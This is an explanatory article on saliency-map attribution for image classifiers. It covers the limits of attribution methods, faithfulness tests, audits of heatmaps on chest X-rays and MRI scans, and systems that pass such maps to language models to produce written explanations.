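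The general proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in a chosen way near the picture and vary as needed elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the family has both.

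Now suppose someone has to choose between two local behaviours, such as "brightening raises the score" and "brightening lowers it", using only the attributions. Let specificity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed rate when the second is true. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No cleverer way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result.

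#### How far it applies in practice

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including contrived ones. Real classifiers are trained on real pictures, and the theorem doesn't rule out that attributions are informative about them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under certain conditions a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

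They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For a sample of pixels, they varied each pixel's value by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether brightening or darkening the pixel gave the higher output, and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing on either question.

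The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on these pictures, although the theorem doesn't cover them, so completeness and linearity can't be the whole reason for the poor results. On data in tables, the simpler local methods sometimes did much better than chance. The image experiments also tested one pixel at a time, but few people use a saliency map to find out what would happen if a single pixel were slightly brighter. They want to know about larger parts of the image, such as beaks and wheels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often attributions for whole regions mislead.

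The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the classifier is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient describes the effect by definition. The proof also does not cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as LIME, but this does not guarantee that their attributions are correct.

The most dependable alternative is to run the classifier on changed pictures. Suppose the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the pixel. For changes of up to $\delta$ in that pixel, $n$ random trials detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

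$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials reach 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels. This brute-force search is impossible for a whole photograph, but a specific question doesn't require it. For example, cutting the tag out of a horse picture to test its effect takes only one additional run.

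The attributions can still be true as a comparison with the baseline, so a text generator could write "compared with a black picture, the beak accounts for 0.5 points of the score". The attributions alone don't support "a brighter beak would raise the score" or "the sky had no effect".

### When methods disagree

Someone who distrusts one map may compute several and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Nearly all thought the scores were not comparable between methods.

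Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a bird picture gives the beak 5, the wing 3 and the sky −2, and another gives them 4, 1 and 3. Ignoring signs, the first ranks them beak, wing, sky and the second beak, sky, wing. For the top three features, the measures are:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | the same features at the top | 3/3 |
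| Rank agreement | the same feature in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | the same feature with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same feature, position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | the two orders as a whole | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | the order within each pair | 2/3 |

The same two explanations agree completely by one measure and hardly at all by another. For a written explanation, the sign of the attribution matters most here, because one text would describe the sky as evidence against the label and the other would describe it as evidence for the label.

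The researchers then compared six methods on a ResNet-18, using 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001 across pixels, and other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly.

Neither result shows clearly how much the methods agree. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, and both were applied to regions that people had outlined by hand, so there were presumably few regions to rank. But when maps rank tens of thousands of pixels, the rank correlation depends heavily on the order of pixels that hardly matter, so two maps could highlight the same head and still have a low correlation. Krishna and colleagues themselves suggest that the size of the image parts strongly affects how much the methods disagree.

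Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. The gradient and integrated gradients treat the toy cat's ears differently because they measure different things, and they conflict only if someone reads both as "importance". Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful, either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two of them may match because they share assumptions.

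*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This may make the model easier to explain, but it doesn't help with an existing classifier unless that classifier is retrained. The methods could also agree on the same mistake.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. The explanations were for tabular data with seven features about criminal defendants, not images. Participants often preferred a method for its theory or for being newer (33%), because its result matched their intuition (32%), or because they thought LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who had run into such conflicts in their own work, half followed personal rules of thumb, about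 a third had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Choosing between maps by intuition brings back the confirmation bias that a second method was supposed to guard against. If one map of the tagged horse highlighted the rider and another highlighted the lettering, most people would probably trust the first, even though the Fisher vector model relied on the lettering.

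## Measuring faithfulness and choosing a method

Researchers can measure how well a map matches the classifier instead of choosing one by intuition. Nobody has the correct map to compare it with, so they alter pictures and see how the classifier's score changes, or build cases in which they know the answer. Many also compare maps with regions that people have marked, which is easier but measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier.

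### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common scores together with RISE. For **deletion**, a program ranks the pixels by attribution, removes them in small batches, highest first, and runs the classifier after each batch. It then plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. A small area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. **Insertion** starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

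The toy cat's score is $\min(1,\ \text{left ear} + \text{right ear}) + 0.5 \times \text{whiskers}$. Each step adds the average of the scores before and after it to the area under the curve. Removing the whiskers first gives an area of $1.25 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.75$.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers, ear, ear | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.75 |
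| ear, ear, whiskers | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.75 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.75 |
| ear, whiskers, ear | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 3.25 | 0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.25 |

The top two orders tie under deletion, although one puts the ears last and the other puts them first. The order "ear, whiskers, ear" is the worst under deletion but the best under insertion. During deletion, the remaining ear keeps the score up. During insertion, one ear is enough for the first term of the formula, so restoring the whiskers next raises the score more than restoring the second ear.

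The two tests even rank the attribution methods differently. The gradient's $(0, 0, 0.5)$ puts the whiskers first and gets 2.75 on both. Integrated gradients give $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, a three-way tie. If the program breaks the tie at random, it picks the order "ear, whiskers, ear" a third of the time, and the average area is about 2.92 on both tests. So the gradient does better on deletion, despite missing two thirds of the score, and worse on insertion. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so a map could overstate the whiskers' attribution a hundredfold without penalty.

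An area also means little on its own, because it depends on the fill and on how quickly the particular classifier's confidence falls. The useful comparison is with the areas that random orders produce on the same picture with the same fill.

### Retraining after removal

A low deletion score may mean that the map marked the right evidence, or that the holes themselves disrupted the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two explanations with ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test picture with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and measured its accuracy. They repeated this for several shares of pixels, up to 90%. Because the new network is trained on pictures with holes, the holes in the test pictures are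 no longer unlike its training data.

With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on intact pictures. Removing the pixels that the gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than random removal did. Removing those ranked highest by a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients lowered it much more.

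This is a serious result against those rankings, but retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose every cat in a collection has ears and whiskers, and no other animal has either. If the researchers remove the ears from all the pictures, the new network can learn to use whiskers and stay perfectly accurate. ROAR would then rate the ears unimportant, even though they contributed two thirds of the original classifier's score. The test shows whether the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones lacked, but it can't establish whether a particular map correctly explains a single decision.

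The holes can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the bird, a retrained network may recognise the species from the outline of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such leaks in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect and removes the need for retraining.

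### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can also test an attribution method on a feature they have added to the data themselves. For example, they can stamp a small tag on all the training pictures of one class, train a classifier and check how much attribution falls on the tag. They first have to confirm that removing the tag changes the prediction, because the classifier may not use the tag if the class is easy enough to recognise without it.

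Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The explanations they tested did poorly when the user did not already know what to look for, especially when the planted signal was something like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a planted signal that the network did not rely on. A planted tag is therefore a fairly easy test. Passing it shows that a method can display a compact, visible feature, but real shortcuts may not be compact or visible.

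*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The renderer can leave out a beak and draw the background behind it, so there is no blank region to fill. One check removes each part in turn and compares the drops in the network's score with the importance the explanation gives each part. Another tests whether the parts marked as important are enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and the methods' strengths varied by criterion.

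Even with complete control over the picture, we still have to decide how to treat redundancy. On the toy cat, removing single parts gives drops of 0, 0 and 0.5, so the gradient would pass the first check perfectly. The check on sets of parts suits this case better because it can show that one ear is enough.

Real photographs rarely allow such control. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents MedGround-Bench, a causally validated test set for attribution on chest X-rays. Causal validation is needed because a doctor's marking shows where the disease is, but a model may reach the right answer without using that region.

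### Overlap with people's markings

Localisation scores compare the map with the marking directly, without this validation. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls inside the marked region. Other scores measure the share of the attribution inside the region, or the intersection over union between the marked region and a box drawn around the bright area of the map.

All of these measures test both whether the map reflects the classifier and whether the classifier uses the part of the picture that a person would. A low score may therefore result from what the classifier uses, as it would for the heatmap that showed a classifier relying on the lettering under the horse. It may also result from the low resolution of the map's grid. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind people on small findings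 and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from a coarse map.

A high localization score can come from position alone. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) kept each map's box the same size but shifted it, placed it at random or centred it in the picture. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), a fixed box succeeded every time. Leaving out cardiomegaly lowered the average accuracy of class activation maps from 0.49 to 0.42. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best of the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one collection, and on two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat them on four to seven, so these controls are hard but not impossible to beat.

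The size of a box also limits its intersection over union. A box $\rho$ times as large as the marked region cannot score above $1/\rho$, however well it is centred. The median box from a class activation map was 5.92 times as large as the marked region, so its score could not exceed 0.17.

Qiu also gives an unusually direct example of a method that does better than others on overlap but worse on faithfulness. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies a class activation map by a map of unusual-looking patches from a separate network trained without diagnoses. At matched box sizes, PACE agreed better with the radiologists' boxes than the other maps did. But when Qiu covered patches and measured the effect on the classifier, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods tested. Both results make sense, since the second network may locate an abnormality without any information about the classifier's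 decision.

The developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model whose attention fell on the relevant region in 90.2% of cases from MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. It argues that measures which reward exact outlines are unsuitable for evaluating attention. That is reasonable, but a looser criterion also makes it easier to succeed by always choosing the same position. The markings can also be questioned. According to Qiu, a single radiologist drew each box in ChestX-ray14, one of the two collections in that comparison, after seeing which finding a program had extracted from the written report.

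### Audits on chest X-rays

Several groups combined these tests in 2026. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) examined attention maps from vision-language models that answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. They tested three versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B: the original, one with a few layers fine-tuned and one with all layers fine-tuned. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model, and two radiology models, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM served as controls.

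The overlap test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. For the original MedGemma, the overlap between the most attended squares and the true box was 0.037. The overlap was 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for random boxes of other sizes and 0.052 for distant random boxes. Attention was therefore slightly less likely to fall on the finding than elsewhere.

On 643 X-rays with precise outlines, no attribution method for the vision-language models put more than 22% of its total attribution inside the outline. Fine-tuning MedGemma raised the pointing-game hit rate of its raw attention from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the share inside the outline levelled off at 21.4%. Multiplying attention by its gradient gave hit rates of 44 to 51%. Attention rollout did no better than chance, and Qwen3-VL's attention had a hit rate of zero.

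For the causal test, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of 256 squares (64 larger ones for Qwen3-VL) with grey in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The table compares the resulting map with raw attention.

| Model | Rank correlation of attention with the occlusion map | Share of the occlusion map inside the true box | Share of attention inside the true box |
|---|---|---|---|
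| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, a few layers tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

Only LLaVA-RAD's attention correlates positively with its occlusion effects, but the model gave the same answer without the picture 99.1% of the time, so those effects are almost zero. Qwen3-VL's attention falls inside the boxes far more often than its occlusion effects do, so its attention map could reassure a radiologist for the wrong reason.

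These correlations are small, and a value of −0.1 means the two maps are nearly unrelated, not opposite. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had slightly positive values of 0.05 to 0.06. Covering one square at a time also misses redundant evidence, such as the outline of an enlarged heart that spans many squares. Integrated gradients also correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effects, at −0.21 to −0.28, and some of that disagreement may come from limitations of the occlusion map.

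The test on CheXagent avoids this problem by hiding the whole marked region at once and comparing the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the marked region with grey reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding a random one. With blur, the difference was 0.692. On the collection used for the overlap test, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. A model can therefore depend on the right region in one hospital's pictures and not in another's.

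The classifiers are a weaker control than they seem. Their Grad-CAM maps clearly beat shuffled maps on every outline measure, which shows that those measures can detect a map that has some information about location. But the strongest MedGemma configuration also beat shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of ten findings, and the published correlations with occlusion don't include the classifiers. On the insertion test, one classifier scored 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order. This gain of 0.024 is statistically clear, but it is no larger than the upper limit that Sadanandan and Behzadan give for the vision-language models. The audit is therefore good evidence against reading the vision-language models' attention maps as explanations, but much weaker evidence about whether Grad-CAM is faithful to a classifier.

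A study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, reported in October 2026, compared heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma and two versions of LLaVA with radiologists' markings. According to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the maps were no more accurate on typical cases than templates that showed where a finding usually appears. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located findings in a way that depended on the particular image only in atypical cases. Typical cases can't show whether a map depends on the image, because a template and a good map will both highlight the usual place.

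Two radiologists also rated heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the better overlap, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma, as The New Indian Express reports, possibly because a broader map also shows the tissue around an abnormality. Agreement with radiologists therefore has at least two measures, overlap and preference. Removing diagnostic information made the localisation worse, and the lead investigator suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap.

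Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, audited integrated gradients on three classifiers, using 1,528 maps from VinDr-CXR. Even for correct predictions, no classifier had more than 15.3% of its attribution inside the radiologists' boxes. When a classifier predicted the wrong finding, the maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance. For one classifier, the maps highlighted the region of the missed finding in about half of all misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart.

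The maps can still be faithful, because the classifier may well have used the abnormal area and predicted the wrong diagnosis from it. Text generated from the maps could then correctly state which part of the lung mattered, and a reader might take that as support for the wrong diagnosis.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested that inference on 303,768 decisions for each of two classifiers. They divided the share of attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. If 80% of the attribution falls on a chest that covers half the picture, the ratio is 1.6. They asked whether this ratio was higher when a finding the classifier reported was really there. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the ratio scored 0.484 at separating right from wrong for the convolutional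 network, where 0.5 is guessing, while the distance between the class score and the decision threshold scored 0.646. Adding the ratio to a detector that already used the classifier's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011.

At two hospitals in Hanoi, more concentrated maps did accompany correct findings, but the combined detector had learned a slight tendency the other way at the training hospital, so it got worse. The ratio is a crude measure, since a map that highlights the wrong lung gets a perfect score, and a finer measure might do better. Chapagai and colleagues also point out a more basic limit, which is that in a network ending in global average pooling, the class activation map is the class score spread over a grid, so it can't independently check that score.

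### Choosing a family of methods

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, propose as a rule of thumb that the further a method is from the way the network computes its decision, the less faithful it can be. By this rule, class activation maps suit a network with global average pooling but are a poor choice for a transformer. Chapagai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Grad-CAM, whose peak hit the marked region for 57.5% of findings on their convolutional network and 38.1% on their vision transformer. The rule is only a starting point, because the right method depends at least as much on the question being asked as on the architecture.

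| Family | Access needed | Passes per picture | Resolution | Evidence against the class | Question answered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | derivatives | 1 to about 50 | pixel | only if the map keeps signs | Which tiny changes would move the score? | misses saturated evidence |
| Integrated gradients | derivatives | 20 to 300 | pixel | yes | How does the difference from a baseline divide among the pixels? | depends on the baseline |
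| Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | inner layers | 2 or 3 | pixel | yes, under most rules | How does the score divide on its way back? | depends on the rules; some ignore the last layers |
| Class activation maps | a late layer | 1 or 2; hundreds for Score-CAM | often 7 × 7 cells | only before the ReLU | Which area supported this class? | blur; lost negative evidence |
| Raw attention, rollout | attention weights | 1 | one patch | no | Where did the tokens draw information from? | no link to the class score |
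| Occlusion, LIME, RISE, Shapley values | scores | hundreds to thousands | square or superpixel | yes, except in RISE's raw values | What happens when parts are hidden? | depends on the fill and the sampling |
| Sufficient or necessary regions | labels | varies | groups of pixels | no | What is enough for the label, or needed for it? | shows one of several valid answers |
| Concept methods | inner layers, example pictures | few, after long preparation | channel or concept | often | What did the network detect? | wrong or vague names |
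| Counterfactual images | usually derivatives, plus a generator | many | whole picture | shown as a change | What would alter the label? | changes that come from the generator |

For a plain "where" question about a convolutional network, a signed class activation map with a few occlusion tests takes little compute and is hard to improve on. If only scores are available, a perturbation method is the obvious choice. Answering a question such as "why husky and not shih-tzu?" requires a map of the difference between the two class scores, whichever family of methods computes it.

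### Tests to run before using a map

A short sequence of tests catches most of the failures described so far. The tests are ordered by how much work they take, except for the planted-feature test, which is needed only once per classifier.

1. Save the signed attributions before rescaling them, with the scores of the picture and the baseline. If the method is complete, check the sum.
2. Compute a map for a clearly wrong class, and another after randomising the last layers. Reject the map if either looks the same as the original.
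3. Hide the brightest region, then hide 19 random regions of the same size and shape. If the brightest region lowers the score more than all the others, the odds of that happening by luck are 1 in 20. Take some of the random regions from the object itself, because any map that finds the object will beat patches of sky.
4. Repeat the previous test with a different fill. The two rounds take 40 runs, less than a tenth of what a full occlusion map needs.
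5. Hide dark regions of the map together as well as one at a time. On the toy cat, this is the step that would find the ears.
6. Plant a visible feature in the training pictures of a copy of the classifier, confirm that the copy depends on it, and check that the method finds it.
7. Before quoting any agreement with people's markings, compare it with a fixed or shifted region of the same size.

A map that fails the second test should not reach a text generator. For the other maps, the evidence record should include the attributions, the measured score drops and the fills used to hide each region, so that the text can include statements that anyone with access to the classifier can check, such as "Hiding the beak with grey lowered the puffin score by 3 points."

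## Giving a map to a language model

A map that passes these tests is still a grid of numbers. It doesn't explain anything until someone identifies what the image shows at the bright cells, and several systems use a language model for that step.

Earlier explanation generators learned from sentences people had written. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues trained one on descriptions of bird photographs. It received features of the picture and the predicted species, and the training favoured sentences typical of that species. Park and colleagues (2018) used reasons people had given for their answers to questions about pictures. In NLX-GPT, from 2022, a single language model produces both the answer and the reason. Such generators can learn what people say about a picture, but not what a classifier used. For the tagged horse, they would write about the mane and the rider even if the tag had produced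 the label. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Saliency Map Verbalization* that the training sentences are also expensive to collect and suit only one task.

### Passing the map as a picture

The quickest way to use a map is to lay it over the photograph as a heatmap and show it to a vision-language model. *LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement et al., 2024) gives GPT-4 Vision the photograph, the saliency map, the classifier's top prediction and the true label. It instructs the model to find the highlighted area and compare it with the prediction, then compare the prediction with the true label to judge whether the background or another object confused the classifier.

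In ordinary use, nobody has the true label. Including it in the prompt also makes it hard to tell whether the text is based on the map. Suppose a classifier mistakes a razorbill for a puffin. Both are black-and-white seabirds, so GPT-4 Vision, given both names and the photograph, could write that the plumage misled the classifier, whatever the map highlighted.

One expert labelled five samples each for classification, object detection and segmentation, and Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely the generated texts matched the expert's interpretations. They put most weight on BERTScore, which compares words using vectors that represent their meaning. The classification texts scored 0.93 on BERTScore and 0.30 on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

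The BERTScore of 0.93 is hard to interpret. Raw BERTScores tend to be high even for loosely related sentences, and there is no comparison with texts that GPT-4 Vision wrote without the map. "Because of its beak" and "because of its wing" would probably score as near matches, although they are different explanations. With one expert and five samples, it is also unclear how much the score would vary or how far two experts would agree. Because the expert interpreted the same maps, a good match shows at most that GPT-4 Vision interpreted a heatmap as an expert would. The heatmap could still be unfaithful to the classifier.

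The overlay has a more practical weakness, which is that its colours cover the object they mark. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, therefore darken the rest of the picture instead. They multiply each pixel by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha(\beta - v)\right)}$$

where $v$ is the map's value at that pixel, from 0 to 1. A pixel with $v = \beta$ keeps half its brightness, and $\alpha$ controls how abrupt the change is. With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a value of 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness and one with 0.2 keeps less than 1%.

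The researchers read the resulting texts and rejected any that contained incorrect information, didn't match the predicted object or contradicted their own score for the map. They accepted 86% of GPT-4o-mini's texts about masked pictures and 76% of those about overlays. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the shares were 79% and 54%. Although they were judging their own system, Gemini's 25-point gap is large enough to take seriously. A drawback of masking is that, with these settings, pixels with values of 0.6 and 1.0 look equally bright, so the picture doesn't show the vision-language model which of them mattered more.

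Nguyen and colleagues also have the vision-language model rate, from 0 to 5, how well the visible part supports the predicted label. A correct prediction with a low rating suggests that the classifier used something other than the object. They tested this on 31 cat-and-dog classifiers, some of them trained on pictures in which every cat had a red dot in the upper right corner. Across 20 pictures per classifier, wrong predictions and low ratings were more common for the classifiers trained with the dot (absolute correlation 0.70). The vision-language model's learned knowledge of cats is useful here because it exposes evidence that isn't part of a cat. It doesn't help when a map outlines the animal regardless of what the classifier used.

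### Passing the map as numbers

An evidence record saves the language model from having to interpret colours, but someone has to decide which parts of the map go into it. Suppose a classifier has labelled a picture "puffin" and the map has only nine cells:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 1.0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The centre cell covers the bird's head, the one to its right the beak, the one to its left the back, and the one below it a rock. If the program keeps cells with at least half the maximum value, only the head and beak remain, and a generator could write "The network labelled this a puffin because of its head and beak." With a threshold of 0.3, the back and the rock also remain. The explanation becomes "because of its head, beak and back, and the rock in front of it", and a reader may well suspect that the classifier relies on the background, even though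 the classifier and the map have not changed.

A threshold of half the maximum is common, but it makes each region's inclusion in the text depend on the value of the brightest one. If the head's value were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the beak's 0.6 would be the maximum and the threshold would fall to 0.3. The text would then include the back and the rock, although their attributions had not changed. Keeping a fixed share of the picture, such as the brightest two cells, avoids this but always produces a "reason", even if all nine cells have almost equal values.

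Programs often then draw a rectangle around each connected region. At a threshold of 0.3, the puffin's region has four cells, but its rectangle has six, including the lower left cell, which has an attribution of 0. If a record gave the rectangle's size, the evidence would appear to fill 67% of the picture, when the region covers 44%.

*Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that works this way. The program applies a threshold to the heatmap, draws the rectangles and uses CLIP to name the object in each one from a fixed list. It then adds the object's position on a 3 × 3 grid, the rectangle's share of the picture, which three of the rectangle's nine parts are brightest, and the main colours. A template turns these details into a caption, which the program sends to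 ChatGPT with a question about the network.

The naming step caused errors. CLIP called a go-kart and its driver a "car", and it labelled one of two identical birds a "kite". Tursun and colleagues corrected both captions by hand before sending them to ChatGPT. For the go-kart, they also asked about the network's possible shortcomings and added a hint that the driver and the kart were equally salient. ChatGPT replied that the network might fail to distinguish the driver from other objects, which largely repeats the hint and is therefore weak evidence about the network.

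ChatGPT also drew conclusions that the captions couldn't support. It concluded from two heatmaps of one photograph that the network could probably tell cats from dogs in general. One of its reports added that strong activation of the "tiger cat" unit would probably lead the network to label the picture a dog, when it would make that label less likely.

CLIP may correctly name what is inside the rectangle without naming the property that the classifier detected there. Generators such as TextCAM, by Zhao and colleagues, instead take their words from the classifier's own channels.

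In *Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, Lor and Lim give language models the whole map as an array of numbers, rather than selected regions. Their classifier checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. To fit the language models' input limits, they shrink the X-ray and the map to 64 × 64 or 28 × 28 values, which they acknowledge may remove subtle but medically important details. Even the smaller array has 784 numbers, and the language model has to infer from a number's place in the array which part of the lung it corresponds to. Lor and Lim also report that the SHAP and gradient maps were not specific to one condition. If the classifier detected two conditions, the language model would have to guess which of them a bright area supported.

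In Lor and Lim's example, the text written without a map contained textbook descriptions of the disease, while the text written with one referred to highlighted regions. They didn't test whether such references were correct. They scored 1,800 captions for readability, length and how often they named the 14 conditions. The prompt already listed all 14 and marked as absent those that the classifier had not predicted, so a caption could score well on the last measure by copying the list. Placing the abnormality in the wrong lung would not lower a caption's score on any of the three measures.

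A record can also summarise many maps. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, use pictures in which people have outlined the parts of each object. They keep the area of the heatmap above 0.5 and compute two shares: how much of a part is bright (recall), and how much of the bright area lies on the object as a whole (precision). They combine the two as

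$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the bright area lies entirely on a bicycle and covers half of its seat, the seat scores $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67$. GPT-4 then receives a JSON file with the median and quartiles for every part, and is told to report the network's strengths and weaknesses and suggest improvements.

GPT-4's reports described low scores for bicycle seats and fish tails as a sign of unreliable detection. But a network can recognise bicycles by their wheels without using the seat, and the file had no data on accuracy for particular parts. Tursun and colleagues found the reports easy to read but lacking in depth, and their suggestions too general. They think the lack of a reference for comparison may be one cause.

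The scores were more useful when people examined them directly. The researchers divided the lungs in chest X-rays into six parts and found that the classifier's maps for COVID-19 concentrated on the left lung and those for viral pneumonia on the right. They retrained the classifier on images with random patches erased. The maps for COVID-19 then covered both lungs more evenly, and accuracy rose from 94.97% to 96.03%. Erasing patches can improve a network for other reasons too, but the scores at least helped the researchers find a specific problem they could act on.

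### From a brain scan to a written report

The brain tumour system in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, May 2026) is one of the more complete examples, and it shows how a map's meaning can change before it reaches the reader. The researchers trained nine convolutional networks on MRI images of three tumour types: glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour. Each network also learned to outline the tumour, using outlines supplied with the images. The best network, InceptionResNetV2, classified 96% of the test images correctly.

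The system computes a heatmap with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM. It uses only the classification output, because a map that also used the outlining task would partly show where the network had learned to draw the tumour's border. The system then applies a threshold to turn the heatmap into a region. It tries every percentile from the 70th, which keeps the brightest 30% of the heatmap, to the 97th, which keeps 3%. For each picture, it chooses the percentile whose region best overlaps the true tumour outline. It then removes small fragments and closes gaps.

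The overlap measure is the Dice coefficient. For a highlighted region $A$ and a true outline $B$, it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The mean was 0.384 for Grad-CAM++, 0.248 for Grad-CAM and 0.236 for Score-CAM. If the region and the tumour are the same size, 0.384 means that more than 60% of the highlighted area lies outside the tumour.

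These results come from test images for which the program already had the true outline. The best percentile threshold varied from 71 to 96, and a new patient has no true outline to help choose it. Using a single percentile for everyone would presumably do worse. Both the network's training and the choice of threshold used outlines, although Nguezet and colleagues present the method as valuable where outlines are scarce because it needs no extra training data for segmentation.

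The search range causes part of the low overlap. The smallest region it allows covers 3% of the picture, so a tumour that covers 1% can't score above 0.5 before the clean-up, even if the region contains all of it. A low overlap does mean that the highlighted region and the tumour are different things, although the later steps treat them as the same. It doesn't prove that the heatmap is unfaithful, since the classifier may have used tissue around the tumour.

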